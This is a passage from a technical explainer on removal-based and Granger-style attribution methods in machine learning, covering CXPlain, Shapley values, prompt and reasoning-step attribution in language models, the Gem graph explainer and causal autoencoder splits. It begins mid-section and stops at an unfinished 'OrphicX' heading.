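On the digits, the best version of CXPlain performed about as well as DeepSHAP, the strongest competitor, which works backwards through the layers of a neural network. On the photographs, it significantly outperformed LIME, the strongest competitor there. CXPlain was also much faster than LIME and SHAP once its explainer was trained. An explainer network designed for images was significantly more accurate on the digits than a general-purpose one.

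These tests resemble CXPlain's training. The explainer learns to predict how masking pixels changes the loss, and the tests measure how masking pixels changes the classifier's confidence. Good results are therefore evidence that the explainer predicts the effects of masking on new images, but much weaker evidence that it identifies what the classifier uses in unmasked images.

Schwab and Karlen also show one photograph in which SHAP and LIME assigned importance to the wall behind a gorilla, while CXPlain assigned it mainly to the animal. They considered CXPlain's result more sensible but acknowledged that this was subjective. If the classifier had learned to associate walls with gorillas, perhaps because many of the photographs came from zoos, an accurate explanation would have to include the wall.

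Choosing a mask is also difficult. Schwab and Karlen recommend masking with zero only when zero has no special meaning, and with the average value otherwise. In the standard digit images, zero means black background, so masking with zero erases ink from a stroke but leaves background pixels unchanged. The gap on the left side of a 3 helps to distinguish it from an 8, but it would always score zero with this mask.

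### Negative scores and redundant inputs

Shares make sense only if no removal score is negative. For a perfect predictor, the average score cannot be negative, but the score for a single case can be, because an input that is generally useful may make a particular prediction worse.

A removal score can be negative, as the earlier example of two independent witnesses to a coin toss shows. Each witness is correct nine times in ten. The coin lands heads, but the first witness reports tails and the second reports heads. With both reports, a perfect predictor gives heads a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 1 bit. Without the first report, that probability is 0.9 and the loss is 0.15 bits, so the first witness has a removal score of −0.85. Without the second, the probability is 0.1 and the loss is 3.32 bits, so the second witness has a score of 2.32. Dividing each score by their sum, 1.47, gives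 shares of −0.58 and 1.58. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is not defined for negative shares.

The witnesses disagree in 18% of cases, so the problem is common even with perfect predictions. In another 1% of cases, both are wrong and each has a removal score of −3.04. The minus signs cancel in the division, so each gets a share of 0.5, the same as when both are right.

The formulas for the mixture of experts and for CXPlain don't prevent this. Averaging can hide the problem in CXPlain, because the explainer isn't given the label and can at best learn the average share for inputs of a given kind. A programmer could set negative scores to zero, but that would erase the difference between an input that had no effect and one that made the prediction worse. Even when all the scores are positive, dividing by their sum discards their overall size. Rises in loss of 0.003 and 0.001 give the same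 shares, 0.75 and 0.25, as rises of 0.30 and 0.10.

Redundant inputs distort the shares in a different way. Suppose a model has three inputs, two of which are copies of each other. Its loss is 0.10 with all three inputs, 0.10 without either one of the copies, and 0.11 without the third input. The third input receives a share of 1, even if almost all of the model's accuracy comes from the copies. If the copies were the only inputs, each share would be 0/0. In a mixture of experts, better auxiliary predictors make this worse, because they learn to predict just as well from the remaining copy. In CXPlain, the result depends on which copies the finished model uses.

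Schwab and colleagues point out that their definition handles combinations of inputs well, because inputs that work only together receive equal credit. In the exclusive-or, for example, each input has a removal score of 1 bit and so receives a share of 0.5. The definition does not help with redundant inputs, which are very common in images because neighbouring pixels tend to be alike.

### Inputs unlike the training data

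Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how much masking alone lowers a classifier's accuracy in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph from ImageNet, a large collection used to train image classifiers, with the average colour. A classifier's accuracy fell from 76.68% on intact photographs to 0.5% on the masked ones. But classifiers that they trained from scratch on similarly masked photographs reached 63.53%.

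The remaining 10% of pixels therefore still contained most of the information that a classifier needs. The original classifier failed because it had not been trained on such images. A removal score computed by masking a trained model's inputs may include a good deal of this effect, though CXPlain makes a much milder change by masking only one block at a time.

Hooker and colleagues proposed a stricter test of importance scores. A researcher masks the highest-scoring pixels in every training and test image, trains a new model on the masked training images, and measures how far accuracy falls. Three popular gradient-based methods did no better on this test than choosing pixels at random. Two methods that combine many noisy estimates did much better. The study predates CXPlain, so it did not test that method.

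Retraining changes what the test measures as well as the accuracy. In a small experiment, Hooker and colleagues generated data with 16 inputs, of which only four contained any information about the label, and masked the 12 uninformative ones first. Accuracy soon fell without retraining, but with retraining it did not fall until they began to mask the informative inputs. They concluded that the test without retraining had wrongly given a bad ranking a good score.

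But all 16 inputs also shared a common source of noise. A linear model trained on all of them can use the 12 uninformative inputs to estimate that noise and subtract it from the other four. Masking the 12 inputs disrupts this subtraction, so the trained model did depend on them. A model retrained without them can cancel the noise using the four informative inputs alone. The test without retraining was therefore a reasonable guide to which inputs that model used, but a poor one to which inputs are needed to predict the label.

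Retraining has other weaknesses. If several inputs are redundant, accuracy may not fall until all of them are removed, which is why Hooker and colleagues repeated the test with different fractions of the pixels masked. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent bias in the test related to how blurry the maps of important pixels are, so a method could do well partly because its maps are blurry.

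*You Mostly Walk Alone* (2021) scores the inputs of models that predict trajectories by comparing performance with and without an input. It describes this comparison as only "loosely related" to Granger causality. One reason is that a causal reading requires a predictor that makes the best possible use of all the information, which a trained model may not do. It also cites an argument that researchers should measure causal strength by randomising an input instead of excluding it.

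### Comparison with Shapley values

The main alternative to removing one input at a time is the Shapley value, which comes from cooperative game theory. An input's Shapley value is the average improvement from adding it, taken across every order in which the inputs could be added. SHAP estimates Shapley values for a model's predictions.

In the example with A and B, suppose the loss with neither input is 0.70. If A is added first, it lowers the loss from 0.70 to 0.20, an improvement of 0.50. If it is added second, it lowers the loss from 0.40 to 0.10, an improvement of 0.30. Its Shapley value is the average, 0.40. The improvements from B are 0.30 and 0.10, so its value is 0.20. The two values add up to 0.60, the full drop in loss from 0.70 to 0.10. The removal scores, 0.30 and 0.10, add up to only 0.40 because they leave out the improvement that A and B share.

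The table compares the two measures in bits of information about a fair coin toss, Y. In the last row, a second person repeats what a witness said and gets it right nine times in ten.

| Inputs | Removal scores | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| Two copies of Y | 0 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Two bits whose exclusive-or is Y | 1 and 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Two independent witnesses | 0.21 and 0.21 | 0.37 and 0.37 |
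| A witness and someone who repeats the report | 0.21 and 0 | 0.37 and 0.16 |

Shapley values give useful copies nonzero scores, and they always add up to the total information. But they are the same for the copies as for the exclusive-or, so they cannot distinguish redundancy from synergy. They also give credit to the person who repeats the witness's report, who knows nothing else about the coin. The removal score gives that person zero, which is an advantage for someone who, like Granger, wants to separate direct influences from inputs that merely accompany them. Someone who wants to divide up the credit for a prediction will usually prefer Shapley values.

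Removal scores also take far less computation than exact Shapley values. For the 100 genes in the cancer experiment, removal scores require 101 measurements of the model's performance, while exact Shapley values require a measurement for every subset of the genes, or about 10³⁰. In practice, SHAP and similar methods estimate Shapley values from a sample of subsets.

This saving in computation comes entirely from removing inputs one at a time. Schwab and colleagues attribute it instead to what the two approaches measure, saying that Shapley values divide up a model's output while Granger causality concerns its error. But *Explaining by Removing*, which classifies 26 methods, treats how a method removes inputs, what it measures, and how it combines the results as separate choices. Some Shapley methods in the classification measure error, and they take just as much computation as those that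 measure output.

The same classification places CXPlain very close to an older method called occlusion. Both replace one input with zeros, but occlusion measures the change in the prediction and CXPlain measures the change in loss. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes CXPlain's scores as causal contributions to the model's output, even though it defines them by the change in error.

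CXPlain's speed does not depend on Granger's definition either. *FastSHAP* (2021) trains an explainer that estimates Shapley values in a single run, without correct values to learn from. It was orders of magnitude faster than methods that calculate each explanation separately. A researcher who is able to train an explainer can therefore choose between removal scores and Shapley values for reasons other than speed.

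### Prompts and reasoning steps in language models

The with-and-without comparison is unusually easy to make with a language model, because the model gives a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Multiplying the probabilities of a response's tokens gives the probability of the whole response. A researcher can therefore calculate how likely the same response would be if part of the prompt were missing. If a response has a probability of 0.20 with a certain word in the prompt and 0.05 without it, the word contributes log₂(0.20/0.05) = 2 bits.

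Text also has an order, like the time series for which Granger designed the test. In *Forget BIT, It is All about TOKEN*, Bai (2025) identifies next-token prediction with Granger causal inference, but offers a general theory of language models, not a way to score tokens. Bai also argues that next-token prediction rests on statistical inference over time instead of genuine logical reasoning. That does not follow, because the task of predicting text does not determine what computations a network performs to do it well.

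Three recent methods that produce scores make the same comparison as Granger but start from other theories. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues, 2026) uses Bayes' rule and the theory of random processes. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) extends existing methods for scoring inputs. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) uses a structural causal model of the kind Pearl developed, which is a set of equations in which each variable depends on its causes.

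Shilpika and colleagues score one prompt token at a time. They average the probability of the response over every token that could have stood in its place, weighting each by how likely the model considers it given the rest of the prompt. This removes the token's influence without deleting the token or inserting an arbitrary mask. The score is the logarithm of the ratio of the response's actual probability to this average. Averaged over prompts and responses drawn from the model's own distribution, the score equals the conditional mutual information between the token and the response.

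Shilpika and colleagues keep negative scores, which mean that other tokens would have made the response more likely. In one example, they gave a small Llama model a short text about the Cassini space probe, labelled "Passage", and asked when the probe was launched. The model gave a muddled reply, and the second half of the word "Passage" had a negative score. When they changed the label to "Sentence", the model answered clearly. A negative score can point to a flaw in a prompt, although we can't tell from one example how often it will.

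Redundancy between tokens remains a problem. The models split "Passage" into two tokens, which scored lower than the single token "Question", as would be expected if each half of a word is easy to guess from the other. Most tokens with scores near zero were predictable from the surrounding text. The experiments covered only seven prompts and eight models with at most 1.7 billion parameters, so they illustrate the method but do not establish how accurate it is.

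Many models write out intermediate steps before answering. If a researcher removes a sentence from the prompt but leaves those steps in place, the sentence may score near zero because the steps still contain everything the answer needs. The conditional Granger test gives zero for the same reason when X affects Y only through a recorded variable W.

Walker and Ewetz address this by tracing influence through the steps. For each sentence the model writes, they score the influence of the prompt and of the earlier sentences in the response. They set negative scores to zero and divide the rest by their sum, so that the shares add up to 1. They then multiply the shares along each path from the prompt to the answer and add the products. Suppose an answer depends 0.2 on a prompt sentence and 0.8 on an intermediate step, and the step depends 0.5 on the same prompt sentence. The prompt sentence's total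 influence on the answer is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6, three times its direct influence.

One test inserted irrelevant sentences into maths problems and measured how many of the necessary sentences received between half and one and a half times an equal share of the credit. Tracing influence raised this proportion from 24% to 42% on the smallest Llama model tested, using a method that masks sentences and measures the fall in the response's log probability. Across five scoring methods and four models, tracing did better in 17 of 20 comparisons.

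The task was fairly easy because each inserted sentence read "Unrelated sentence." Irrelevant facts and numbers would be a harder test. Multiplying shares assumes that influence spreads linearly, which Walker and Ewetz present as a useful simplification, not a description of how the model works internally. They report that allowing negative scores made the results substantially worse, because positive and negative influences could cancel along a path.

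Wei and colleagues score every reasoning step for its influence on every later step. Their method, AttriCoT, divides the prompt and response into units such as sentences and deletes each unit in turn. One run of the model after each deletion shows how the probabilities of all later units change, so the number of runs grows only in proportion to the number of units. A linear regression then turns these changes into scores. In the default version, which deletes a single unit at a time, the coefficients are the removal scores unless the researcher adds a penalty on large coefficients.

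To test the scores, Wei and colleagues removed the units that scored highest for a later step, up to 20% of the earlier text, and measured how much less likely that step became. They used four reasoning models and five sets of questions in mathematics, science, logic and general knowledge. In 19 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, AttriCoT did better than the closest earlier method that required the same number of runs. It also did much better than asking a language model to rank the steps by importance.

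AttriCoT had an advantage in this comparison because its scores and the test both use the change in the probability of the actual text. The closest competitor measures changes across all possible next tokens. On school-level maths problems, doubling the number of runs by also deleting pairs of units improved the results by less than 1%. A linear model gains little from these pairs because it cannot represent redundancy between steps. For example, if two steps state the same number, deleting either one may have little effect, while deleting both has a large effect.

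Wei and colleagues call their approach local because it concerns one particular piece of text. Deleting a step and running the model again is an intervention on the model's input, so the scores are causal in that limited sense. But the later text stays fixed, so the score measures only how much less likely that exact wording becomes. Without the deleted step, the model might have reached the same answer in different words. Testing this requires having the model rewrite the rest, usually many times, which takes far more computation.

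## How is it used to find the part of a graph behind a prediction?

A graph neural network that predicts whether a molecule causes mutations takes in every atom and bond, but a chemist checking the prediction wants to know which few mattered. The usual explanation is an explanatory subgraph, a small set of nodes and edges offered as the reason for the prediction. Lin, Lan and Li (2021) looked for such subgraphs in *Generative Causal Explanations for Graph Neural Networks* by applying the static Granger test to edges. Their method, Gem, takes its comparison of losses from CXPlain and, like CXPlain, trains a second model to explain new cases.

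Gem searches only the part of the graph that can affect the prediction. This is everything within three steps of the node when a three-layer network classifies a single node, and the whole graph when the network classifies a whole molecule. The ideal explanation is the set of at most K edges there that has the most mutual information with the network's output. Checking every set is impractical. The average molecule in one of Lin and colleagues' datasets has 30 bonds, and there are about 155 million ways to choose 15 of them. Gem therefore starts by scoring edges one at a time.

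### Deleting one edge

The researcher runs the trained network on the full graph, deletes one edge, and runs it again. The rise in the loss is the edge's removal score. If the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 for the whole molecule and 0.5 without a certain bond, the loss rises from 0.15 bits to 1 bit, so the bond scores 0.85 bits. Scoring every bond in a molecule with 30 bonds takes 31 runs, one on the whole molecule and one with each bond removed.

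Removing part of the input is simpler for graphs than for images, because an edge can be deleted without putting a placeholder value in its place. But many networks update a node using the average of its neighbours, so deleting one of a node's four edges raises the weight of each remaining neighbour from 1/4 to 1/3. The score then reflects this change in weights as well as the missing information. Deletion can also produce graphs unlike any in the training data, such as a molecule with a broken ring.

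Gem is meant to explain the network's prediction, but like CXPlain, it measures the loss against the true label. When the network misclassifies a molecule, deleting the bonds that caused the error lowers the loss, so those bonds get negative scores and are left out of the explanation. The network that Lin and colleagues explained misclassified 11.5% of these molecules, and a programmer would most want to know what the network relied on in those cases.

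Occlusion, the older method that CXPlain closely resembles, can also score edges by deleting them. He, Rafiey and colleagues (2025) proved in *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* that occlusion is equivalent to an even simpler method in networks without nonlinear steps. The simpler method takes the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes as the edge's weight changes. The equivalence holds if each layer's use of an edge gets its own score.

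### Edges that depend on one another

Ranking edges by these scores is not enough when a graph has cycles. Lin and colleagues point out that cycles stop edges from contributing separately, because a node's direct neighbour can also be its neighbour at two steps.

Suppose a network classifies node T by whether node A is within two steps of it, and A can reach T through either B or C. The two routes are redundant, like two copies of an input, so deleting any one of the four edges (T–B, B–A, A–C and C–T) leaves one route intact. The loss doesn't change, and every edge scores 0 even though the prediction depends entirely on these edges.

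Gem deals with this by deleting edges cumulatively. It sorts the edges from the lowest score to the highest and tries deleting each in turn from whatever is left of the graph. If the loss rises, Gem restores the edge and records the rise as its weight. Otherwise the edge stays out. In the square, deleting T–B costs nothing, and B–A then leads nowhere, so Gem discards both. A–C and C–T are now the only route, so deleting either raises the loss and Gem keeps them. If more than K edges survive, Gem removes those with the smallest weights. (The printed algorithm subtracts the losses in the wrong order, which would remove the most important edges first. The good results of this step suggest that the program itself does not.)

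This procedure finds one sufficient route but doesn't show that there were two. The route it keeps depends on the order in which Gem happens to try edges with equal scores. A reader who sees only T–C–A might wrongly conclude that B was irrelevant.

Lin and colleagues add rules about the form of the explanation. The main rule is that it must be connected, so after each deletion Gem keeps only the largest connected piece of the graph. This suits chemistry, where a molecule's behaviour often comes from a functional group, a small cluster of bonded atoms. In images of tissue where each node is a cell, the relevant cells may be scattered, so a researcher would turn the rule off.

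The connectedness rule is based on knowledge of the subject rather than of the network. If a network relies on two groups at opposite ends of a molecule, a connected explanation has to include the atoms between them or leave one group out. The largest connected piece may also leave out the node whose classification Gem is supposed to explain. The rules make explanations easier to read, but Lin and colleagues still have to assume that edges can be selected independently. Their later method, OrphicX, uses a learned representation of the graph instead of separate edges.

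### Training the explainer

The procedure so far, which Lin and colleagues call distillation, needs the true label and many runs of the network. For new graphs, Gem uses an autoencoder trained on the distilled subgraphs. Its encoder is a graph neural network that gives each node a list of 16 numbers. Its decoder multiplies two nodes' lists entry by entry, adds the products and converts the sum to a weight between 0 and 1 for the edge between them. Training brings these weights close to the distilled ones, and the K edges with the highest weights form the explanation.

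The encoder also needs an input that identifies the node being explained, so Gem labels the target node 0, its neighbours 1, their neighbours 2, and so on. For whole molecules, where there is no target node, the labels describe each atom's position in the structure. The explainer doesn't use the internals of the network it explains, unlike PGExplainer, an earlier method that scores edges using the network's internal representations of the nodes.

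This design cannot always reproduce the result of distillation. In the square, B and C are equally far from T and have the same neighbours, so the encoder gives them identical numbers. The edges T–B and T–C therefore get equal weights, as do B–A and A–C. With K = 2, the explainer would normally keep both edges at T or both edges at A, and neither pair connects A to T.

### Houses, cycles and molecules

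Lin and colleagues compared Gem with PGExplainer and with GNNExplainer, which learns a new set of edge weights for every prediction it explains. They fed each explanation back into the trained network and measured explanation accuracy, the percentage of cases in which the network made the same prediction from the subgraph alone as from the full graph.

Two of the four datasets were artificial. In the first, 80 "houses", each a square with a triangular roof, were attached to a random network of 300 nodes, and the task was to tell whether a node was in the top, middle or bottom of a house or outside one. In the second, 80 six-node cycles were attached to a binary tree, and the task was to tell which nodes were in cycles. The other two datasets contained real molecules. Mutag has 4,337, labelled by whether they cause mutations in a bacterium, and NCI1 has 4,110, screened for activity against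 cancer cells.

The table gives explanation accuracy in per cent for a selection of sizes.

| Data | K | Gem | GNNExplainer | PGExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Houses | 5 | 93.4 | 82.4 | 71.9 |
| Houses | 6 | 97.1 | 88.2 | 90.7 |
| Houses | 9 | 99.3 | 94.1 | 94.1 |
| Cycles | 6 | 86.1 | 14.3 | 94.4 |
| Cycles | 8 | 92.5 | 74.6 | 77.0 |
| Cycles | 10 | 95.4 | 96.1 | 89.4 |
| Mutag | 15 | 66.3 | 67.1 | – |
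| Mutag | 30 | 83.4 | 80.9 | – |
| NCI1 | 15 | 56.9 | 59.3 | – |
| NCI1 | 25 | 68.9 | 69.6 | – |
| NCI1 | 30 | 72.8 | 72.0 | – |

Lin and colleagues report a 30% improvement over GNNExplainer on the houses at K = 5, but by their own figures it is 13%. The 30% matches only the improvement over PGExplainer (93.4/71.9 = 1.30).

Gem did best in most settings, but it lost to PGExplainer on the cycles at K = 6, and narrowly to GNNExplainer on the cycles at K = 10, on Mutag at K = 15, and on NCI1 at K = 15 and K = 25. Many of the differences are too small to mean much. The 0.8-point gap on Mutag amounts to three or four of the 434 test molecules, and the artificial datasets had only 50 and 45 test nodes. The large gaps at small K are better evidence for Gem. On the molecule datasets, PGExplainer could be compared only on the mutagenic molecules of Mutag, where it scored 22.5% at K = 15 and Gem scored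 64.0%.

Gem was also the fastest once trained. On the houses it took 0.5 milliseconds per explanation, compared with 6.7 for PGExplainer and 265.2 for GNNExplainer. These times exclude preparation. Distilling 1,000 Mutag molecules took 90 seconds, and training on about as many took under 6.

Distillation alone produced subgraphs with much higher accuracy than those from the trained explainer, an autoencoder. On Mutag at K = 15, accuracy was 90.7% for distillation and 66.3% for the explainer. On NCI1, the figures were 82.0% and 56.9%. Some gap is expected, because distillation searches each training graph directly and uses its label. But the Granger comparison evidently found good subgraphs, and the explainer failed to learn much of what it found.

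Many users would do better to skip the autoencoder, since distillation took only 0.09 seconds per molecule. Lin and colleagues suggest skipping it for graphs with known labels. This should work for unlabeled graphs too if the researcher measures the loss against the network's own prediction, which would also correct the mismatch between Gem's aim and its formula.

Lin and colleagues did not test gradient methods, because earlier studies had found them inferior to GNNExplainer and PGExplainer. That now looks like a significant omission, because He, Rafiey and colleagues report that gradients are consistently a strong baseline and often beat more sophisticated methods. They also report that on some datasets existing explainers struggle to do better than randomly chosen edges. *GNNX-BENCH* (Kosan, Verma and colleagues, 2023), whose survey of methods includes Gem, found that no explainer was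 best on every dataset and that all the methods tested became unstable on noisy data.

### Keeping a subgraph and removing it

Explanation accuracy measures whether a subgraph is sufficient for the prediction. Kosan and colleagues also measure whether it is necessary, meaning that removing it from the graph changes the prediction. In the square, the route through C is sufficient but not necessary, because the route through B remains.

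Granger's criterion tests necessity, meaning whether the error rises when something is removed. Gem therefore chooses edges for their necessity but is judged on whether the resulting subgraph is sufficient for the prediction. Cumulative deletion brings these two standards closer together, because each edge it keeps is necessary given the edges left at that point. High explanation accuracy still doesn't show that the network used this subgraph rather than an equally good one.

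Some researchers use "explanation accuracy" for a different measure, which is how closely an explanation matches a subgraph known in advance to be correct, as *BAGEL* (2022) describes. In artificial data, the correct subgraph is supposed to be the planted pattern, or motif, such as the house. Lin and colleagues compared their explanations with the planted houses only by eye, in a few pictures, but Tortorella (2025) still describes evaluation against motifs as the typical procedure.

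### Why a planted motif can be the wrong answer

The house pattern determines a node's label because the researcher built the data that way, but the network may have learned something else that gives the same labels. Faber and colleagues (2021), in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*, criticised scoring explainers against this kind of pattern. *Probing GNN Explainers* summarises their objection as a possible mismatch between arbitrary planted patterns and the network. With such a mismatch, an explainer would score badly if it correctly reported what the network uses, and well if it marked the house regardless of what the network does.

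Himmelhuber, Joblin and colleagues (2021), in *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations*, found such shortcuts in the house data. They gave a trained network various fragments of the graph around the nodes where the roof meets the walls. The network nearly always predicted correctly from the whole house, the square alone or the triangle alone, with about the same confidence. The house therefore contains more than the network needs for these nodes, so an explainer that returned just the triangle would describe the network correctly but score lower because of the missing edges.

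The choice of K can also give away the answer. A house and a cycle each have six edges, and researchers usually choose K with this in mind, as Lin and colleagues did for both artificial datasets. On real data, nobody knows the right size. Himmelhuber and colleagues found that when GNNExplainer was limited to six edges, the network changed its prediction for 66% of the nodes at the tops of houses.

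The measure of agreement can also overstate how well an explainer finds the motif. A common measure is the probability that a randomly chosen motif edge ranks above a randomly chosen edge outside the motif. For the nodes where roof and walls meet, GNNExplainer scored 0.98, but its top six edges included only about half of the house's edges. Most edges in the graph are far from the house and easy to rank low, which raises the score.

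*GraphFramEx* compared methods on artificial benchmarks and found that the best was personalised PageRank, which ranks nodes by how often a random walk from the target node visits them. Personalised PageRank uses the graph but not the trained network, so these benchmarks mostly test whether a method can find the parts of the graph close to the target. Gradient methods did better on tasks with more complex graphs.

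Mutag, a dataset of real molecules, has a similar problem. PGExplainer's developers treated two groups of atoms, NO₂ and NH₂, as the cause of mutations, but Lin and colleagues found that a third of the 752 molecules with an NH₂ group are not mutagenic. In two examples, PGExplainer found the NO₂ group, but the network gave the resulting subgraph a low probability of being mutagenic. Gem's subgraphs also included a carbon ring, and the network classified them correctly. PGExplainer's answer therefore matched the supposed motif but did not account for the network's prediction.

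Some evidence does support using motifs to compare explainers. *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2022) ranked explainers on the houses, the cycles and Mutag, once by agreement with the motifs and once by whether their subgraphs were necessary and sufficient for the prediction. The two rankings were highly correlated. Motifs may therefore be a fair guide to which explainer is better overall, even if they are a poor guide to whether a particular explanation is correct. However, the comparison covers only datasets with accepted motifs, so it doesn't show whether the agreement extends to other data.

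Better benchmarks would help, and *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* offers a generator that produces many kinds of graphs with known explanations. But checks based on the network's behaviour can also fail. Azzolin and colleagues (2026), in *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them*, studied networks that produce an explanation along with each prediction. They found that the explanation can be unrelated to how the network makes its prediction, and that most existing measures of faithfulness can miss this. An attacker could exploit this to hide a network's use of sensitive attributes, but it also happens unintentionally.

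### Bitcoin fraud and faulty sensors

*Detecting Fraud in Financial Networks* (Nguyen, Boersma and Acar, 2025) adapts Gem's edge scores to Bitcoin. The data form a graph of 203,769 transactions and 822,942 wallets, with edges connecting each wallet to the transactions it took part in. About 2% of each are known to be fraudulent, and most have no label. A graph neural network called SAGE-FIN flags suspicious wallets and transactions, and the edge scores are meant to show an auditor why each was flagged.

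For each flagged node, the program deletes each edge within four steps of it, one at a time, and lists those whose deletion raises the loss. The explanation is the ten highest-scoring edges that form a connected subgraph containing the node. This fixes the flaw in Gem's rule about the largest piece. The program has no autoencoder, so it needs a new round of deletions for each explanation.

In the first of two examples from Nguyen and colleagues, the network gave a wallet a 0.84 probability of being fraudulent. With only the ten chosen edges, the probability was 0.89, and with the top six it was 0.96. In the second, a legitimate transaction's probability of being legitimate rose from 0.83 to 0.91 with only ten edges. The ten-edge probabilities are close to the originals, and Nguyen and colleagues take this as proof that these edges drove the decisions.

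Another possible reason for the rise in the wallet's probability is that the explanation leaves out evidence against fraud. Deleting an edge that counts against fraud lowers the loss for a node labelled fraudulent, so the method never selects such edges. The edges it does select make the wallet look more suspicious than the full graph does. An auditor deciding whether to freeze someone's account needs to see the evidence for and against fraud. Ranking edges by the size of their effect, and showing its direction, would be an easy improvement.

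The examples also lack a baseline. The wallet keeps its own 56 features, such as the total amount it has sent and received, however many edges are deleted. The network might have flagged it with no edges, or with ten chosen at random, but the study tests neither. The features are clearly informative, since XGBoost, a standard decision-tree method, detected fraud better than SAGE-FIN, with F1 scores of 0.887 for wallets and 0.920 for transactions. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged cases that are fraudulent, with recall, the share of fraudulent cases that are flagged. The study reports F1 scores of about 0.81 for SAGE-FIN on both tasks, but the scores calculated from its reported precision and recall are 0.79 and 0.77.

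Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that hidden confounders could mislead anyone looking for the actual causes of fraud. Confounders matter less for explaining the network, because deleting an edge is an intervention on the network's input. Nguyen and colleagues also leave out time, although the data are divided into 49 periods. They could have used Granger's original test to check whether one wallet's past activity helps to predict another's.

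*An Explainable GNN Framework for Component-Level Anomaly Diagnosis* (2026) describes a system for diagnosing machinery faults that does use time order, but to build the graph through Granger causality. A separate neural network predicts each sensor's next reading from the recent readings of all the sensors, and a training penalty pushes the weights of unhelpful sensors to zero. Each remaining sensor with a high enough score gets an edge to the sensor it helps predict, and a graph neural network then works on the resulting graph. The edges show which sensors help forecast others, not which edges led the network to report a fault. They can also reflect confounding, for example when a heavy load affects one sensor a moment before another.

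## How can a model learn to split its input into a causal and a non-causal part?

The methods so far score the raw inputs in the data, such as pixels, genes or edges. These are often poor units for the static Granger test, because neighbouring pixels, or alternative routes through a graph, can replace one another. An autoencoder can learn better units, and a researcher can divide its representation into two blocks. The causal block, α, is meant to drive the outcome, and the non-causal block, β, holds whatever else the decoder needs to rebuild the input.

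Two earlier examples show how an encoder could help. When X₁ and X₂ are both copies of Y, each has a removal score of 0. An encoder needs only one number to describe the pair, and withholding that number loses the full 1 bit. When Y is the exclusive-or of X₁ and X₂, each input scores 1 bit, although Y contains only 1 bit in total. An encoder could store whether the inputs differ in α and the value of X₁ in β. Both inputs can be rebuilt from these two numbers, but α alone predicts Y, and β carries no information about it.

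Nothing in ordinary autoencoder training favors such a split, because the model can rebuild the input equally well however the information is divided between the blocks. Training must also reward putting the right information in α.

### Changing α while holding β fixed

*Generative causal explanations of black-box classifiers* (O'Shaughnessy, Canal and colleagues, 2020) used a split of this kind to explain trained image classifiers. It assumed a simple causal graph in which α and β produce the image X, and the classifier turns X into its output Ŷ. Changing either block changes the image, but only a change in α should change Ŷ. For a classifier that recognises colours, α would control an object's colour and β its shape.

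The arrows in this graph are correct by construction, because the decoder produces images from α and β, and the classifier reads those images. As with masking, the causal claim is about the model. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues chose the classifier's output as the target instead of the true label because they wanted to explain the classifier, not the objects in the pictures.

They measured the influence of α by its information flow, which Nihat Ay and Daniel Polani introduced in 2008. Information flow is mutual information calculated from P(Ŷ | do(α)) instead of P(Ŷ | α). Confounders can make the two differ. Here the program draws α and β independently at random, and nothing else in the graph influences α. Setting α therefore gives the same distribution of Ŷ as observing it, so the information flow equals I(α;Ŷ). O'Shaughnessy and colleagues warn that this equality depends on their modelling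 choices, and that mutual information in general measures only correlation.

Training maximises

I(α;Ŷ) + λD,

where D measures how closely the decoder's images resemble real ones and λ sets its weight. Without D, α could change the classifier's output by producing images that never occur. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues compare this to telling a rejected loan applicant that a negative number of late payments would have secured the loan. Masking has the same weakness, as the classifiers that failed on mostly grey photographs showed.

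To estimate I(α;Ŷ) in the digit experiment below, the program draws 100 values of α, pairs each with 25 random values of β, and runs the classifier on the resulting 2,500 images. Averaging over β gives the probability of each class for each value of α. If half the values of α give an average probability of 0.9 for the digit 8, and the other half give 0.1, then I(α;Ŷ) is 0.53 bits, the same as for a single witness to the coin toss.

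Putting every number in α would also maximize I(α;Ŷ), but it would not separate the causal part from the non-causal part. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues therefore begin with all the numbers in β and add more until the decoder stops improving. They then move numbers from β to α one at a time, raising λ as needed to preserve image quality, and stop when I(α;Ŷ) levels off.

This procedure put one number in α and seven in β for a classifier that told handwritten 3s from 8s with 99.6% accuracy. Changing α while holding β fixed opened or closed the loops that distinguish the two digits, and the classifier's output changed with them. Changing β altered features such as slant and stroke thickness but did not change the output. A map of important pixels cannot separate the loops from the slant and thickness, because the same pixels show all three.

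O'Shaughnessy and colleagues also ran an experiment on small pictures of T-shirts, dresses and coats, with two numbers in α and four in β. They replaced one number at a time with a random value, decoded the result and ran the classifier on it. Accuracy fell significantly when the number was in α, and hardly at all when it was in β. This is better evidence than a few rows of digits, because they used the whole validation set and intervened on every number in the same way.

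### More than one split can fit

Even a perfect score leaves some doubt about what the blocks represent. Suppose images differ in only two independent ways: the loop is open (a 3) or closed (an 8), and the stroke is thin or thick. The classifier responds only to the loop. In the natural split, α records the loop and β records the thickness. But β could instead record whether the image is in the group "thin 3 or thick 8" or the group "thick 3 or thin 8". This β is also independent of α if all four kinds of image are equally common. The two blocks still determine the image, and I(α;Ŷ) is still 1 bit. Yet changing α while holding β fixed now turns a thin 3 into a thick 8, which wrongly suggests that the classifier responds to thickness.

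O'Shaughnessy and colleagues proved that the ideal split is correct in one simple case. If the data form a round, bell-shaped cloud and both the decoder and the classifier's boundary are linear, the best α moves an input straight across the boundary, and β moves it along the boundary. There is no such guarantee for neural network decoders. *Counterfactual Contrastive Analysis* (2026) describes a method for separating features common to all images from those specific to a class. It acknowledges that neither this method nor similar recent ones can identify a unique split without strong assumptions. The digit experiment suggests that networks can find the natural split anyway, perhaps because it is easier to learn.

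### OrphicX

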